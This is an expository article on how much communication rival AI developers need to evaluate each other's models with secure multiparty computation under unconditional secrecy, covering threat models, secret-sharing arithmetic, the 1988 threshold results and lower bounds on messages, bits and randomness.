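# How much rival AI developers must communicate to evaluate models jointly under unconditional secrecy

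## What a joint audit computes and what must stay secret

Secure multiparty computation (MPC) is a cryptographic technique that lets several parties compute a function of their private inputs and learn only the agreed output. Danish sugar-beet farmers have used it to trade production contracts without showing their bids, and Boston employers have used it to compile pay statistics. AI developers could use it to test each other's models. In a safety evaluation, someone runs a set of prompts through a model and grades the answers. The model and the prompts often belong to different organisations, and neither wants to show its part to the other. With MPC, they could obtain the score and keep the rest private. The drawback is that their machines must exchange messages throughout the computation. When secrecy has to hold against an opponent with unlimited computing power, researchers have proved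 lower bounds on how much communication any protocol needs.

*PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, from OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, describes two options without such a tool. Either the AI company sends its model to the evaluator and risks its intellectual property, or the evaluator sends its prompts to the company and risks revealing the test.

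In practice, the evaluator is usually the one who gives up secrecy. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, know of no outside evaluator who has received a leading model's weights (the numbers set by training that make up the model) in readable form to protect a benchmark. Evaluators instead send their prompts in plain text to the developer's servers, and the prompts can then end up in training data, by accident or otherwise. Xu and colleagues (2024), cited in the paper, found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of the 31 models they tested. Trask and colleagues propose using a secure enclave, a processor region that its operator cannot read, and have tried this in a pilot.

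*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) defines a mutual privacy problem using four sets of information. Let P_M be what the model's owner wants to keep from the evaluator, and R_E what the evaluator needs from the owner. Let P_E be what the evaluator wants to keep from the owner, and R_M what the owner needs from the evaluator. The problem exists when P_M overlaps with R_E and P_E overlaps with R_M.

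Each side wants to keep secret some information that would help the other. Owners guard weights, architecture, training methods and training data, and an evaluator can often do better work with some of these. The owner has no real need to read the evaluator's prompts, but does want assurance that the evaluator stays within agreed bounds, and the obvious way to get it is to watch the evaluator work. Evaluators object because leaked prompts no longer measure anything once a model has trained on them, and because some prompts, such as those about cyberattacks, may be dangerous in themselves.

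Bucknall and colleagues argue that reliable evaluations need privacy on both sides, and that current practice neglects the evaluator's privacy. An owner who hosts the model can log every query. Some developers offer not to retain data, but it is unclear whether those offers extend to outside evaluations or whether anyone could verify them. Bucknall and colleagues also consider the objection that an owner who knows the evaluator's methods can help. After an early audit of one of Anthropic's models, the company's staff said they realised they could have helped the auditors find more. Bucknall and colleagues reply that giving the evaluator deeper access would bring many of the same benefits. That seems only partly right, because a tester who does not know how to draw out what a model can do will score it too low, and cryptography cannot correct that error.

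The evaluators discussed so far do not build models. A rival developer is a harder case, as events at Anthropic in 2026 show. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company plans to embed outside evaluators and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. METR, an independent evaluator, has already examined Anthropic closely. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic explained that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

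Unlike most evaluators, a rival can immediately use an architectural trick it learns. A rival that supplies the tests also gains when the other company's model does badly, so it has a motive to cheat as well as to snoop. Contracts protect competitors less well from each other, because it is hard to prove where a competitor got an idea.

### The audit as a function

In an example audit with three developers, A holds a model of 10^12 parameters (individual weights) at 16 bits each, or 2 terabytes. B holds 10,000 secret prompts of 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) each, or 20 megabytes at two bytes per token. C has no input and receives one score. The round figure for the model's size is plausible, since Trask and colleagues describe frontier models as growing beyond trillions of parameters.

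Written as a function, with a dash for "nothing", the audit is

f(W, T, –) = (–, –, s), where s = G(p_1, M(p_1)) + … + G(p_10,000, M(p_10,000)).

W stands for A's weights, T for B's list of prompts p_1 to p_10,000, and M(p) for the answer the model with weights W gives to prompt p. G is a grading rule that all three have agreed on, which assigns 1 to a safe answer and 0 to an unsafe one. The function also specifies who learns s, and the developers could instead decide that all of them should learn it.

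If nobody cared about secrecy, B would send A 20 megabytes, A would send C a couple of bytes, and the audit would be complete. This is the baseline for measuring how much extra communication secrecy requires. Practitioners tend to assume that the amount is prohibitive. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), a design for checking AI-assisted funding decisions, leaves MPC out of its near-term architecture, partly because MPC's communication "scales poorly with model size". Whether it has to scale that way is a mathematical question, and the answer depends on what kind of secrecy the developers want.

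In a second version of the audit, each of n developers brings a model and perhaps a test set too. The output might be n scores, or only a yes or no on whether every model stays within some limit. A similar case arose in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. He published OpenAI's figures. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied with Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and remarked that "labs rarely share this kind of data".

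The two sets of figures cannot be compared directly, however. Faisal reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) that each company measures on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared. OpenAI's data is its internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), and OpenAI is unlikely to share that with a competitor. A common measure could be the loss of every developer's model on every developer's secret text, which for five developers means 25 pairings. MPC is very well suited to computing these losses.

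In both versions, MPC hides the inputs, but all the parties must know the function. Trask and colleagues point out that the code that runs a model can hold trade secrets too. A can hide its architecture by supplying a description of it as an input, which the agreed function then reads and executes. This makes the computation larger, and the others still learn the maximum size the function allows.

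### What counts as secure

Cryptographers define security by comparison with an imaginary arrangement in which A and B give their inputs to an incorruptible person, who computes the score, tells C and forgets everything else. A protocol is secure if it lets corrupt parties learn or cause only what they could have learned or caused under that arrangement.

A company counts as "corrupt" if it cheats, or if it is honest but has a spy on its servers. A passively corrupt party follows the protocol but tries to learn more from what it sees. For example, B's engineers might run the agreed software but save every message and search for traces of A's weights. An actively corrupt party may also deviate from the protocol. B might send malformed messages to try to make A's machines reveal something in reply, or A might tamper with its own messages to raise the score.

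The threshold t is the largest number of colluding parties, out of n, against which the protocol's guarantee holds. For the three developers with t = 1, the guarantee holds against any one of them acting alone, but not if B and C pool what they have seen. An honest majority means that fewer than half of the parties collude, so n is at least 2t + 1. The threshold can therefore be at most 1 with three developers and 2 with five. Protocols for this setting usually use secret sharing, which splits a value into pieces so that t pieces reveal nothing about it, but enough pieces restore it.

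Security also comes in different strengths:

- Perfect security allows no error and no leakage at all. B receives no output, so the messages that B sees must follow exactly the same probability distribution whatever model A enters. C's messages may depend on the score and on nothing else about A's and B's inputs. More computing power is no help to a snoop, because there is no difference to find.
- Statistical security allows a negligible amount of both, for instance a probability of 2^-40 (about one in a trillion) that something leaks or that the score is wrong. It too holds against unlimited computing power.
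- Computational security protects the secrets only against adversaries with limited computing power. The messages may contain A's entire model in encrypted form, and the secret lasts as long as the encryption does.

Perfect and statistical security are together called unconditional, or information-theoretic, security. Unconditional security assumes nothing about computing power, but despite its name, it still assumes that no more than t parties collude, that outsiders cannot listen in on the lines, and that nobody has broken into A's machines.

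The main advantage of unconditional secrecy is that a rival cannot store the messages now and decrypt them in twenty years. A's model will probably have little commercial value by then, but B's prompts may stay sensitive for longer if, for example, they deal with chemical weapons. By that reasoning, the case for unconditional secrecy is stronger for the tests than for the weights, although the weights take up 100,000 times as much space.

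The communication theorems measure messages by their entropy, written H, the average number of bits needed to describe a random quantity. H is the sum of p log₂(1/p) over all possible values, where p is the probability of each value. If C will receive only a pass or fail, the first line below gives the entropy of that result when C thinks both are equally likely, and the second when C is already 90% sure of a pass.

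H = 0.5 × log₂(2) + 0.5 × log₂(2) = 1 bit

H = 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(10) ≈ 0.47 bits

By the same rule, a parameter that is equally likely to be any 16-bit number has an entropy of 16 bits, and A's whole model has an entropy of at most 1.6 × 10^13 bits. Trained weights follow patterns, so its actual entropy is lower.

A transcript is all the messages exchanged on one link between two parties. If the reader can tell where a transcript ends, its average length in bits is at least its entropy. So if a theorem shows that the transcript between A and C has an entropy of at least h bits, A and C must send each other at least h bits on average, whatever encoding they use.

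### False inputs and revealing scores

An MPC protocol accepts whatever model A enters, just as the incorruptible person in the definition would. Even security against active corruption does not guarantee that A has entered the model its customers use.

Bucknall and colleagues worry that owners could "swap out" versions between testing and deployment, and they compare this to the Volkswagen scandal. Some Volkswagen cars contained software that recognised the official emissions test from signs such as steering wheel position and speed, and let the emission controls underperform the rest of the time. An AI developer could cheat more easily, because it knows when the test is and can submit a safer model than the one it deploys.

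A can partly remedy this by publishing a fingerprint of the deployed model, a short string computed from the weights, and having the agreed function check that W matches it. Someone must still verify that A's servers run the model with that fingerprint. Because a fingerprint is far shorter than a model, many possible models share each one, and in theory a developer with unlimited computing power could find another model with the same fingerprint. The check therefore depends on a computational assumption even when the secrecy is unconditional.

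B can cheat in the same way by filling its list with trick questions that any model would fail, since keeping the prompts secret also hides the cheating.

The incorruptible person would also tell C the score, regardless of what C might infer from it. A score between 0 and 10,000 can take 10,001 values, so it carries at most log₂(10,001), or about 13.3 bits. Revealing one score is harmless, but revealing scores from repeated audits may not be if C publishes them or passes them on to A and B.

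Suppose A wants to know what is in B's tests. It could submit its normal model to one audit, then submit to the next a version that deliberately fails whenever a prompt mentions nerve agents. The score would drop by the number of such prompts that the normal model had passed. Recovering all 20 megabytes of prompts this way would take at least 12 million audits, but a few dozen might give A a decent list of topics to train on.

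B can do the same to A, and more efficiently. It picks 13 prompts that each test something about the model's behaviour and enters the first once, the second twice, the third four times and so on, up to 4,096 copies of the last, for a total of 8,191. B fills the remaining places with prompts whose grades it already knows and subtracts those grades from the score. The remainder, written in binary, shows which of the 13 prompts the model passed, assuming that it always answers the same prompt in the same way. A rule against duplicates would not stop B for long, because B could reword the prompts. If the audit outputs an average loss to many decimal places, B can even learn the exact probability that A's model assigns to a text that B chooses. Bucknall and colleagues note that access to such probabilities has made it possible to extract undisclosed details of a model, such as the width of its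 internal layers.

Repeated scoring can inflate a leaderboard result without any break-in. Trask and colleagues recount a finding by Singh and colleagues (2025) that one leading company tested 27 private variants of a model on the public ranking Chatbot Arena and then published the best. In the running example, if 27 equally good variants each passed about half of the prompts and their errors were independent, luck alone would make the best score about one percentage point too high.

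Competitors can learn something from even a single accurate number. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki acknowledging that publishing OpenAI's loss figures "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". The developers can limit what competitors learn by capping the number of audits, reducing the output to pass or fail (at most one bit each time), or letting only C see it. They have to agree on these limits among themselves, and a coarser output makes the audit less useful.

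### Audits that are not fixed functions

For MPC, the parties must fix the function beforehand, usually as a circuit, which is a long list of elementary additions and multiplications called gates. The number of gates must not depend on the secrets, or the running time would reveal some of them. If answers may run to 1,000 tokens, the machines compute 1,000 tokens for every prompt, even those the model answers with one word.

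Many standard tests can be run this way, including multiple-choice questions and loss on a fixed text, which doesn't require the model to generate anything. Tests that sample answers at random also work if the developers generate the random numbers jointly. One advantage of MPC is that a circuit can use the probabilities a model assigns to each next token without revealing them to anyone. Evaluators like to work with these probabilities because they give steadier results than sampled answers. A second model can grade the answers if the developers accept the extra gates.

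Human graders are a problem because they have to read the answers. In the enclave pilot that Trask and colleagues describe, staff of the evaluating institute, AVERI, read and graded the outputs. Under MPC, human grading would make the answers themselves the output, up to 20 megabytes of text from A's model instead of 13 bits. In audits of training data, checking whether a data set contains a given item is a fixed function, but Bucknall and colleagues think such queries are probably not enough for someone searching for harmful content without yet knowing what it looks like.

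Tests of agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools, are the least suited to MPC. When an agent looks something up on a live website, the reply is not among anyone's inputs, and the request has to leave the computation in readable form, so whoever operates the tool sees what the model is doing. MPC can run in stages and carry secret values from one stage to the next, but each outside request is then another output. The developers could instead put a simulated computer inside the circuit, but they would have to turn every step of that computer into gates, and a simulated internet is a poor substitute for the real one. This limitation matters more as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. A fixed list of 10,000 prompts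 is unlikely to capture them.

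## 1988: three developers can compute in unconditional secrecy, two cannot

Until 1988, every general method of MPC relied on encryption that an opponent with enough computing power could break. That year two groups showed, independently of each other, that the parties can do without this assumption if enough of them are honest. Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson (1988), in *Completeness Theorems for Non-Cryptographic Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computation*, considered n parties with a private line between each pair, and proved two results:

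- If fewer than n/2 parties collude passively, the parties can compute any function with perfect security.
- If fewer than n/3 parties collude actively, the parties can still compute any function with perfect security, and the cheaters can neither falsify the result nor stop the others from obtaining it.

They also proved that these limits are the best possible. If n/2 or more parties collude passively, or n/3 or more actively, some functions have no secure protocol.

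Chaum, Crépeau and Damgård reached the same thresholds by a different method in *Multiparty Unconditionally Secure Protocols*. Their protocol against active cheating has an exponentially small chance of failing, so its security is statistical, whereas Ben-Or and colleagues achieved perfect security. Both papers were short conference versions that left out parts of the argument. Asharov and Lindell published the first full proof of the Ben-Or result 23 years later, in *A Full Proof of the BGW Protocol for Perfectly-Secure Multiparty Computation* (2011).

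"Any function" includes the audit. Computers work with bits, and every operation on bits can be built from addition and multiplication, because "not b" is 1 − b and "b and c" is b × c. The parties therefore only need a way to add and multiply numbers that none of them can see.

### Adding and multiplying shared numbers

The method starts with a form of secret sharing that Adi Shamir published in 1979. A small example can use arithmetic modulo 7, where only the numbers 0 to 6 exist and anything larger wraps around, so 4 + 5 = 2. (A real audit would need at least 65,536 numbers to fit a 16-bit parameter.) Developer A holds one parameter of its model, 2, and Developer B holds one number from its prompts, 3.

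A picks a random slope, say 1, and draws the line 2 + X, whose value at X = 0 is A's secret, 2. A keeps the value at X = 1 and sends the value at X = 2 to B and the value at X = 3 to C. B shares its secret, 3, in the same way, using a random slope of 3, which gives the line 3 + 3X. The table shows the two shares each developer then holds, and their sum and product.

| | Secret | A's share | B's share | C's share |
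|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's number | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| B's number | 3 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Sum | 5 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Product | 6 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

C's share of A's number is 5. For each of the seven numbers that A might hold, exactly one line passes through that number at X = 0 and through 5 at X = 3. A chose the slope at random, so all seven are equally likely from C's point of view, and no amount of computing will narrow them down. But if B and C compare their shares, 4 and 5, they see that the line rises by 1 at each step and must have started at 2.

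The developers can add shared numbers without communicating. The three sums 2, 6 and 3 lie on the line 5 + 4X, so they are already proper shares of 5. The developers can also multiply a shared number by a publicly known constant without communicating.

Multiplying two shared numbers is harder. The products 4, 1 and 4 lie on the curve (2 + X)(3 + 3X), which modulo 7 is 6 + 2X + 3X². Its value at X = 0 is 6, the right answer, but determining such a curve takes three points, while a line takes only two. Multiplying by another shared number would require four points, and there are only three developers. Ben-Or and colleagues also point out that the curve is not random, because it is always the product of two lines, so revealing it could give away more than the answer.

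The developers therefore have to get back to a random line with the same value at X = 0. The procedure here is a simplified one from the lecture notes by Cramer, Damgård and Nielsen (2009), in *Multiparty Computation, an Introduction*. It uses the fact that for any curve of this kind, modulo 7,

value at 0 = 3 × (value at 1) + 4 × (value at 2) + (value at 3).

In the example this gives 12 + 4 + 4 = 20, which is 6 modulo 7. The formula uses only additions and multiplications by known constants, which the developers can do on shares. So each developer treats its own product as a new secret, shares it along a fresh random line, and applies the formula to the three shares it then holds.

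| | For A | For B | For C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shares its 4 along 4 + 2X | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| B shares its 1 along 1 + 5X | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| C shares its 4 along 4 + 4X | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| New share by the formula | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The new shares 1, 3 and 5 lie on the line 6 + 2X. The developers now hold the product in the same form as the original numbers and can keep computing with it. At the end of the audit, they all send C their shares of the score, and C works out the score by finding the value at X = 0 of the line through those shares.

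### What the multiplications cost

In this procedure each developer keeps one of its three new numbers and sends the other two, so every multiplication requires sending six numbers. With n parties, it requires sending n(n − 1). Damgård and Nielsen, in *Scalable and Unconditionally Secure Multiparty Computation*, later made the total proportional to n instead of n², but the total is still also proportional to the number of gates.

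A language model performs roughly one multiplication per parameter for each token it reads. The audit covers 10 million tokens, so a model with 10^12 parameters would need about 10^19 multiplications. With six two-byte numbers sent per multiplication, the developers would send a total of 1.2 × 10^20 bytes, or 60 million times the size of the model.

The developers can communicate far less than this, because most multiplications in a model belong to long sums of products, and addition requires no communication. If each output of a layer is the sum of 10,000 products, each developer can add up its 10,000 local products and reshare only the total, which divides the traffic for that layer by 10,000. Models also contain many steps that are neither sums nor products, and some of these are harder. Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues note in *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live*, the report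 on the Danish sugar-beet auction, that comparing two shared numbers is much harder than adding or multiplying them.

Extra parties can also reduce the number of messages. Ben-Or and colleagues observe that the parties need to return to a low-degree curve only when the degree is about to become too high for their points to determine the curve. Five developers who guard against a single snoop can therefore multiply four shared numbers together before they have to exchange anything.

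Most of the communication is needed because both sides have secrets. If A published its weights, they would be known constants, and multiplying B's shared prompts by them would take no communication. These figures describe particular protocols. The 1988 papers did not show that communication has to grow with the number of multiplications, and a cleverer method might avoid that growth.

Before the first multiplication, A must send shares of its whole model to B and C. Each share is as large as the number it belongs to, so B and C each receive 2 terabytes. C must store this data, which looks like noise, to receive a two-byte score.

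The lines between developers also have to be private. Chaum and colleagues describe such lines as very practical and suggest handing over messages on paper or using conventional encryption, but they add that the protocol is only as strong as its lines. If A sends C's shares over the internet with ordinary encryption, the audit is only computationally secure, because with enough computing power B could decrypt them and combine them with its own. Unconditional secrecy would require either a physically protected cable or a random key as long as the messages. Couriers could deliver a 2-terabyte key on a disk, but delivering keys for all the later traffic would be harder.

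### Why two developers cannot do it alone

With two parties, "fewer than n/2" means none, so the theorem protects neither from the other. No protocol can do so for every function, and one small counterexample is enough to prove this.

Suppose A and B want to know whether both would agree to pause training. Each answers 1 for yes or 0 for no, and the result is the logical AND of the answers, which is 1 only if both are 1. A developer that answers yes will learn the other's answer from the result, but one that answers no gets a 0 in either case and should not learn how the other answered.

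Cramer and colleagues prove by contradiction that no perfectly secure protocol for this exists. In such a protocol, each message would depend only on the sender's answer, the sender's random choices and earlier messages, and the last message would give the result.

1. Let both developers answer no. B must not be able to tell whether A said yes or no. So for any transcript that can occur in this case, there must be some random choices with which A would have sent exactly the same messages after a yes. Otherwise B could rule out a yes.
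2. Now let A answer no and B answer yes. The transcript ends with the result 0. This time, A could not have sent the same messages after a yes. If it could, the same transcript would be possible when both answer yes, and the protocol would announce 0 when the right result is 1.
3. So if A has answered no, it can run a test. It goes through all the random choices it might have made and checks whether any of them, together with a yes, would have led to the transcript it sees. If so, B said no. If not, B said yes.
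4. A has now learned B's answer after saying no itself, which the protocol was supposed to prevent. The assumed protocol therefore cannot exist.

An opponent with unlimited computing power can complete the search in step 3. A real company might need longer than the age of the universe, which is why two parties can compute AND if they accept computational security.

Allowing a tiny error doesn't help. *Characterizing Optimal Security and Round-Complexity for Secure OR Evaluation* (Jhanji, Maji and Meyer, 2017) shows that every two-party protocol for OR, which is AND with yes and no swapped, has an error of at least 1/6 in either accuracy or privacy. The paper gives a three-message protocol that achieves 1/6, but statistical security would need errors closer to one in a trillion. It also shows that a privacy error of ε forces an accuracy error of at least 1/2 − 2ε, so with no leakage, the announced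 result can be no more reliable than a coin toss.

Some functions are safe for two parties to compute because the result would reveal their inputs to each other anyway. For example, A and B can add two numbers by telling each other the numbers, since each could subtract its own number from the sum to find the other's. In *A zero-one law for Boolean privacy*, Chor and Kushilevitz (1991) showed that if half of the parties may collude, the only functions with a yes-or-no result that the parties can compute privately are those where each party reduces its input to one bit and the result depends on whether the number of 1s is odd or even.

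The audit is not on that list. Suppose A's model might explain how to make a nerve agent, and B's list might contain a prompt requesting that explanation. All else being equal, the score drops only if the model would give the explanation and the list contains the prompt. This is an AND, and Jhanji and colleagues note that any function containing an AND also has an error of at least 1/6. So A and B cannot run the audit on their own with unconditional secrecy if both want to see the score.

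Larger groups need an honest majority for the same reason. If four developers could compute AND securely against any two of them, A and B could each play two of the four roles and so compute AND securely between themselves, which is impossible.

Two rivals who don't want to add a third developer need some other kind of help. Cramer and colleagues mention encryption, a limit on how much both parties can store, and a noisy communication line. *Multiparty Computation from Somewhat Homomorphic Encryption*, by Damgård, Pastro and colleagues, describes a trusted dealer who hands out related random numbers in advance and never sees the inputs.

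### Active cheating and the fourth party

The three-party protocol offers little protection against a developer that breaks the rules. In the multiplication above, B was supposed to share its product, 1. If B shares 2 instead, the formula gives 12 + 8 + 4 = 24, which is 3 modulo 7, and the developers continue with 3 instead of 6. The new shares still lie on a line, so B could ruin A's score this way without anyone noticing.

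A fourth party, D, lets the developers correct such errors. Suppose the four hold shares 3, 4, 5 and 6 of A's number, on the line 2 + X, and B falsely reports a 1 instead of its 4. The reported shares are then 3, 1, 5 and 6. Only one line passes through three of these four points, and it gives the secret as 2 and shows that B's report is false. Without D, the reports would be 3, 1 and 5. These points don't lie on a line, so the developers would know that someone had lied, but they could not tell which secret was right because the three pairs of points give different ones (5, 2 and 0).

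Multiplication is still awkward with four parties, because three points determine the curve on which the local products lie, and the fourth can reveal an error but not correct it. Ben-Or and colleagues solve this by adding checks in which each party must show that it multiplied correctly. With five parties and one cheater, most of these checks are unnecessary.

Chaum and colleagues argued that three parties could not withstand one active cheater even with a broadcast channel, which guarantees that everyone receives the same message. Suppose A gives B and C one share each of a secret, and B later misquotes its share. C cannot tell whether B is lying now or A lied earlier, and A could not have broadcast the share without revealing it. The argument holds for perfect security but turned out to be wrong for statistical security. Cramer and colleagues credit Rabin and Ben-Or with the first protocol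 that uses broadcast to tolerate any minority of active cheaters with negligible error. Beaver, in *Secure Multiparty Protocols and Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems Tolerating a Faulty Minority*, likewise raised the limit on active cheaters among n parties from n/3 to n/2.

Applied to small groups, the thresholds that Cramer and colleagues list give the following maximum numbers of colluding parties.

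| Parties | Passive, perfect | Active, perfect | Active, statistical, with broadcast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 7 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Three developers who expect cheating can manage without a fourth party if they accept a one-in-a-trillion risk and have a public bulletin board that none of them can tamper with. They need a fourth party if they want perfect security or can communicate only over private lines.

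The fourth party also lets the computation finish if one developer quits, because every multiplication needs points from three developers and three would remain. With only three developers, A could stop the computation by quitting as soon as it suspects that the audit is going badly.

### Choosing parties that will not collude

C is the weak point of the three-party audit because it could help B reconstruct A's model or help A read B's prompts. C has no input of its own to protect, so it loses nothing by selling its secret shares to either side.

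Passive collusion also leaves no trace. B and C can follow the protocol perfectly and pool their shares afterwards, and as Cramer and colleagues remark, the other parties cannot check whether anyone has deleted old data. Unconditional secrecy protects A's model from future computers, but the shares never expire. If B buys C ten years after the audit and both have kept their shares, B can recover A's old model.

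The parties must also be separate in practice. If B and C rent machines from the same cloud company, that company may be able to read both sets of shares.

The sugar-beet auction, held in January 2008, is an encouraging precedent. Bogetoft and colleagues describe how about 1,200 farmers submitted bids to three servers, which used Shamir's scheme with passive security. One server represented Danisco, Denmark's only buyer of sugar beets, another represented the growers' association, and the third belonged to the research project that built the system. Danisco could have used the bids against the farmers when renegotiating their contracts, so the farmers would have been reluctant to let it run the auction. Some farmers had pledged their contracts as collateral for debts to Danisco, so Danisco would not accept an auction run without it. The organisers considered paying a consultancy to act as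 a trusted auctioneer, but rejected this as very expensive, and the two sides would still have had to agree on the consultancy's security rules.

The auction worked with three parties partly because the buyer and the farmers had opposite interests, which gave them little reason to collude, and none of the three seriously suspected the others of active cheating. Rival AI developers can't count on either condition, and B and C may well have a common interest in A's model. But A and B could usefully copy the farmers, who supplied inputs without running any servers, if they trusted three outside organisations to run the servers without colluding.

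An independent evaluator such as METR, a university or a government institute could run one of the servers. Each would see only random-looking numbers, which should make it easier for A to agree. But each server has to store a share of the entire model and do about as much arithmetic as running the model would take, and few non-profits have such hardware. Governments can afford it, but a government may also be able to force companies in its own country to hand over their shares. If all the servers are in one country, its government may be able to collect every share and recover the secret data.

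An institute can help even if the developers don't trust each other. Cramer and colleagues describe a more general theorem by Hirt and Maurer, in which the parties list the coalitions they fear instead of setting a single threshold. Perfect security against passive collusion is possible exactly when no two of the listed coalitions together include everyone. Suppose the parties are developers A, B and C and an institute D, and that any two developers might collude but D would never join them. The feared coalitions are then A with B, A with C, B with C, and D alone. No two of these include all four parties, so a secure protocol exists, although it would be impossible to protect against every possible pair among the four. One option is to run the five-party protocol with D operating two of the five servers. Reconstructing any number then takes three shares, while D holds only two, as does any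 pair of developers.

This arrangement fails if D colludes with even one developer. It also doesn't give perfect security against active cheating, which requires that no three of the coalitions together include everyone. Here three of them do: A with B, A with C, and D alone.

If the developers can't rule out collusion by a majority, they can add encryption as a second protection. Chaum's *The Spymasters Double-Agent Problem* presents protocols in which a colluding minority learns nothing even with unlimited computing power, while a colluding majority still has to break the encryption. In a three-party audit of this kind, B and C could no longer read A's weights just by combining the information they hold.

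## 1992 to 2004: the first lower bounds on messages, bits and randomness

The 1988 protocols established what a group of developers can compute with unconditional secrecy, but not how little communication they need to do it. In the 1990s cryptographers began to find that minimum for addition, which is also the basis of the joint audit that needs the least communication. With addition, five developers could learn how many serious safety incidents they had in total last quarter without any of them revealing its own number. They could also each run an agreed test on their own model and publish only the average score.

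### Adding up incident counts

A picks a secret random number from 0 to 99, adds its count and sends the result to B. B adds its count and passes the new total to C, and so on around the ring. Totals above 99 wrap around.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 3 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| Number sent on | 61 | 61 | 68 | 69 | 73 |

E sends 73 back to A, who subtracts 58 and gets the total, 15. B saw only 61, and since A's random number could have been anything, every count for A is still equally likely. The developers sent five messages. Without secrecy, four of them would each send the fifth their count, so secrecy adds one message.

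The ring does not protect a developer's count if two others collude. B sent 61 to C and D received 68 from C, so together they know that C had 7 incidents. In general, a developer that exchanges messages with only t others has no protection if those t collude, because they have seen everything it sent and received. To protect against t colluders, each developer therefore needs at least t + 1 partners. Each message involves two developers, so the group needs at least n(t + 1)/2 messages.

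*A communication-privacy tradeoff for modular addition* (Chor and Kushilevitz, 1993) gave a protocol that uses n × ⌈(t + 1)/2⌉ messages for n developers, up to t of whom may collude. Five developers need 5 messages to protect against one snoop and 10 to protect against two or three. Protection against three out of five is possible because addition doesn't require an honest majority. Four colluders could always subtract their own counts from the total to find the fifth.

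*Communication and Randomness Lower Bounds for Secure Computation* (Data, Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran, 2015) credits Chor and Kushilevitz with matching lower bounds for every t up to n − 2. It credits Franklin and Yung (1992) with an earlier bound for XOR, which is addition modulo 2 and shows whether the number of 1s is odd or even. If t is a fixed fraction of n, the number of messages must grow in proportion to n². Franklin and Yung also considered parties that may quit halfway, and found that computing many sums at once then does not reduce the communication needed for each one.

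In the ring, only A learns the total. If A then tells the other four, the protocol takes nine messages. In 2016, Damgård, Nielsen and colleagues proved in *Unconditionally Secure Computation with Reduced Interaction* that nine is the minimum for the XOR of five bits against one snoop, and they extended the result to other functions with a yes-or-no output. In their model, collusion is passive, security is statistical, and everyone learns the output. An eavesdropper can see who sends a message to whom and how long it is, but cannot read it. If a party could have sent a message but stays silent, the silence counts as a message because it can also carry information.

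For XOR, the minimum is (n(t + 1) − 1)/2, rounded up, plus n − 1. AND takes at least one message more.

| Developers | Colluders | Messages for XOR | Messages for AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 5 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| 5 | 2 | 11 | 12 |
| 7 | 3 | 20 | 21 |

These numbers are exact for one colluder but only lower bounds for more than one. The AND column also applies to threshold questions, such as whether at least three of the developers had an incident.

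The proof builds on the argument about partners. Until a party has exchanged messages with more than t others, all of those others might be colluding, so the messages so far must be compatible with any input it could have. The result is therefore undetermined until the last party has passed that point, and each of the other n − 1 parties must then receive another message to learn it. Thousands of parties could save messages by sharing their inputs within small random committees and hoping that no committee is entirely corrupt, but five developers are too few for this.

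The same paper shows that with n = 2t + 1 and passive collusion, t of the parties can send one message to each of the others at the start, go offline, and receive one message from each at the end. With five developers, two could take part this way while the other three run the computation. No protocol allows more than t parties to take part this way.

But message counts don't measure size, and A could put its whole 2-terabyte model into one message. Data and colleagues point out a bound on bits for the case where A and B each supply a number and C learns the sum. Each of the three pairs of developers must exchange at least as many bits per sum as one number takes, even if they compute many sums together. One protocol that meets this bound starts with A sending B a random number r. A then sends C its own number plus r, and B sends C its own number minus r. With two-byte numbers, this takes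 6 bytes in total, compared with 4 without secrecy.

At these prices developers have no technical excuse for not publishing joint totals, although one that had seven incidents can still enter zero.

### Why the developers need random numbers

No protocol for the XOR of three or more parties' bits can be private without random choices. If all parties followed fixed rules, the first message that depended on its sender's input would depend on nothing else, because every earlier message would be the same whatever the inputs were. The recipient could therefore work out the sender's bit, which they could not do from the XOR and their own bit alone.

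One random bit is enough to compute the XOR of any number of bits against a single snoop, because the parties can use the ring. According to Data and colleagues, Kushilevitz and Mansour found a protocol for n parties, t of whom may collude, in which the number of random bits grows like t² log(n/t). Gál and Rosén later showed that the log n is unavoidable once two or more parties may collude. Blundo and colleagues determined the exact number of random bits needed for sums when all but two parties may collude. Kushilevitz and Rosén studied how parties can trade random bits for speed. The ring uses very few random bits but is slow, because each developer has to wait for the one before it.

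Any laptop can supply these amounts of randomness for incident counts. But developers can still lose unconditional secrecy if they reuse random numbers or use software to stretch a short random seed into a long sequence. If A uses 58 again next quarter, B can subtract A's two messages and see how much A's count has changed. If A stretches a seed, an opponent with unlimited computing power can try every seed, so the secrecy is only computational. This matters more for the full audit, because A needs 2 terabytes of true randomness to share its model with a fresh random slope for each parameter.

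### One message each

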